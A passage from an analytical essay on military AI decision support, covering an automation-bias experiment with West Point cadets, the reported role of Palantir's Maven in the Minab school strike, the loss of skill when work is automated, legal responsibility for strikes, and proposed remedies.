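In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves.

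| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). For the public, the two rates were almost equal. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it.

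Some of the public's apparent automation bias may instead reflect difficulty telling the aircraft apart. Their practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart, while AI was spreading quickly.

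The cadets may have been less averse to AI advice than the public, although Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were no less averse. They count 1,592 rounds with AI advice. If 702 people did five easy rounds each and had AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 1,560 such rounds in total. So the count apparently includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, and somebody who kept a right answer counted as averse. The cadets were probably right more often at first, so more of their unchanged answers would have been agreements with the advice.

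The advice in this experiment was wrong about as often as it was right. A real system would be right much more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate. The experiment may therefore make people look more careful than they would be after a year with a good system. It also tested only whether people follow bad advice, and could not test whether they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

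### Maven and the school at Minab

The US military already uses decision support on a large scale. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents them to planners. It can suggest targets and help staff decide which to attack first and with what weapons, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to point out places of interest but does not directly create targets. In February 2024, after attacks in Iraq and Syria, the US said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped to identify targets for particular strikes, according to the organisation Airwars.

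In the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team reviewing them all in that time would have had 86 seconds per target, and 20 teams dividing the work would have had about 29 minutes per target. These figures only illustrate the pace, because planners probably prepared many of the targets well before the war.

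On that first day, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. In March, officials described preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and had been attacking an Iranian base next door. The school building had once been part of that base. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators also examined whether AI was to blame.

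Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* details a September Bloomberg report that the investigators had found three contributing causes: faulty intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who protect civilians and an order for an overwhelming assault, which had left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying faults in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

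Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because relying on software to catch an old record is a human mistake. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the target was sound, which is the kind of error that the West Point experiment could not test. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But the published reports do not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, a point that The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also stresses.

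An old record can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used databases that still listed the embassy at its former address. At Minab, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A slower review might have caught the mistake, or it might have relied on the same old record. The investigators' full report could help settle this, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October officials planned to withhold it until after the American elections. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper had said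 in May that the investigation was "coming to an end".

A separate UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. Its report is not binding, and it concerns American responsibility, whatever part the software played.

### Practice and the loss of skill

People learn to notice what is out of place by seeing many ordinary cases. The officer in the quiet house had been to enough house fires to expect noise and moderate heat, so he could feel that something was missing. An analyst who has searched thousands of images of real barracks may react similarly to a playground inside a supposed one. If software searches the images and passes on only the doubtful ones, a new analyst won't learn what ordinary barracks look like.

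The same could happen to planners. Writing a routine plan for refuelling aircraft teaches an officer how long things take and which units are usually late. Years later, as a commander, she may sense that a plan is too tight. An officer who has only approved such plans may have learnt much less, although she has seen more of them. Armies will probably automate routine plans first, because they have plentiful data and clear aims.

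The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and their colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

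The difference of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in the meantime. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to the marks on the screen. Lost skill and reduced attention would both be bad for patients on a day when the system was switched off, but the remedies would differ, since a doctor can regain attention faster than skill.

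There seems to be no similar study of commanders or their staffs. Researchers would need to know how well officers planned before the software arrived and then test them regularly with it switched off. They would also have no measure of a good plan as clear as the adenoma counts that hospitals use. The skill may take ten years to develop, so the first officers to miss the practice could reach senior command before anyone noticed.

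Simulation could make up for some of this. Commanders have never had much practice at war, and software could give them more than any earlier generation had. An officer who makes five hard decisions in each of two exercises a year makes 100 in ten years. With a simulator and a machine opponent, she could make ten a day and reach 100 in two weeks. She could try the same situation five different ways and see each result immediately, which is impossible in a real battle. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also improved by practising on examples from a machine.

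But officers in a simulator, as in any exercise, partly learn what its designers believe about war, and a real enemy may not fit those beliefs. Armies can reduce this risk by using several simulators built on different assumptions and checking each against records of real operations. Simulation is most promising for tasks where such records exist, such as moving a brigade across a river, and least promising for judging whether a campaign will make an enemy negotiate. For routine staff work, a cheaper method is to have officers write some plans by hand and compare them with the software's.

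### Who answers for the decision

When a strike goes wrong, the commander can blame the staff, the staff can blame the software, and the software's maker can blame the data. The law gives a fairly clear starting point for deciding who is responsible. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, though its law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, so a commander can't meet them by saying that a program ranked the target first.

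How much an officer can check a target before approving it depends on the time available. If an order to hit 1,000 targets in a day leaves a few minutes for each, the officer can do little checking. Whoever gave the order has in effect decided how much checking there will be, and should answer for that. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior officers write standing procedures that have staff trust a system more than its accuracy deserves, the fault lies with those senior officers, even if each operator follows the procedures perfectly.

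According to Bloomberg's account of Minab, some of the staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, while Palantir says that this was not its responsibility. If both are true, nobody was checking for it. A headquarters can find such gaps in advance by naming someone for each task. An intelligence officer could be responsible for the age of the records, a technical officer for the software's known faults, and the commander for the intent and the limits. Dividing the work could give the commander an excuse, so he should also have to answer for going ahead when he knows that nobody is responsible for one of these tasks.

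Like the emergency manager, the commander can fairly be held responsible for following advice only if he understood the reasons for it and could have refused it. If an army has him sign each strike without giving him the time to question a ranking or the freedom to reject it, it is using him mainly to take the blame.

A public inquiry can examine these arrangements even when no court could convict anyone. Criminal law usually requires more than an honest mistake, so staff who reasonably trusted an old record may have committed no crime. The families would still have a claim to an explanation and to compensation from the state.

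### Proposed remedies

CSET recommends five measures that a military unit could adopt with its existing software. Pfaff is more concerned with designing the whole arrangement of people, data and machines. He proposes measuring how well that arrangement fits the environment where it operates.

| Problem | CSET | Pfaff |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not suit the situation | Commanders set the time, place and conditions for its use | Measure how well it represents the battlefield |
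| Staff trust it too much or too little | Train and examine operators, and recertify units regularly | Make uncertainty visible, and measure whether the system helps people form plausible explanations |
| The same mistake happens again | Appoint an officer for responsible AI, and record every incident | Measure whether feedback improves later decisions |

Pfaff's main objection to the usual methods is that a record of past accuracy helps least with judging plans. A person can look at a photograph and confirm that the software has found a tank. A plan's outcome is weaker evidence of its quality, because the best available plan can fail and one that rests on a coincidence in the data can succeed. Officers then tend to trust plans that match their own experience, which reinforces their existing biases.

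He is right about this, but his own measures face a similar problem. Before a war, an army can measure only how well its system fits an exercise, and staff who know the measure can learn to do well on it. CSET's proposals are less ambitious and easier to carry out, since an army could begin examining its operators within months. The West Point results give only a little support to training, because the experiment did not separate the effect of the cadets' training from that of their other advantages.

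At Minab, a rule like CSET's might have barred staff from using any target record that nobody had checked against recent images. Pfaff's first measure would have required someone to compare the software's picture of the site with the site itself. Either check would have worked only if staff had time for it, and the reported order for an overwhelming assault had reduced that time. Neither set of proposals would necessarily preserve the skills that officers learn from routine work. CSET's regular certification could do so if each unit also had to plan an operation with the software switched off.

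A headquarters could also test directly whether its staff notice what the software misses. Before an exercise, organisers would plant a few false records, such as a school still listed as a barracks, and afterwards count how many the staff had caught. The test should cover a busy day as well as a quiet one, because people who catch nine out of ten false records with an hour to check may catch far fewer with two minutes.

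Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such tools could catch a record like the one for Minab. They also give staff another reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike, so users need to know which faults the tools cannot detect.
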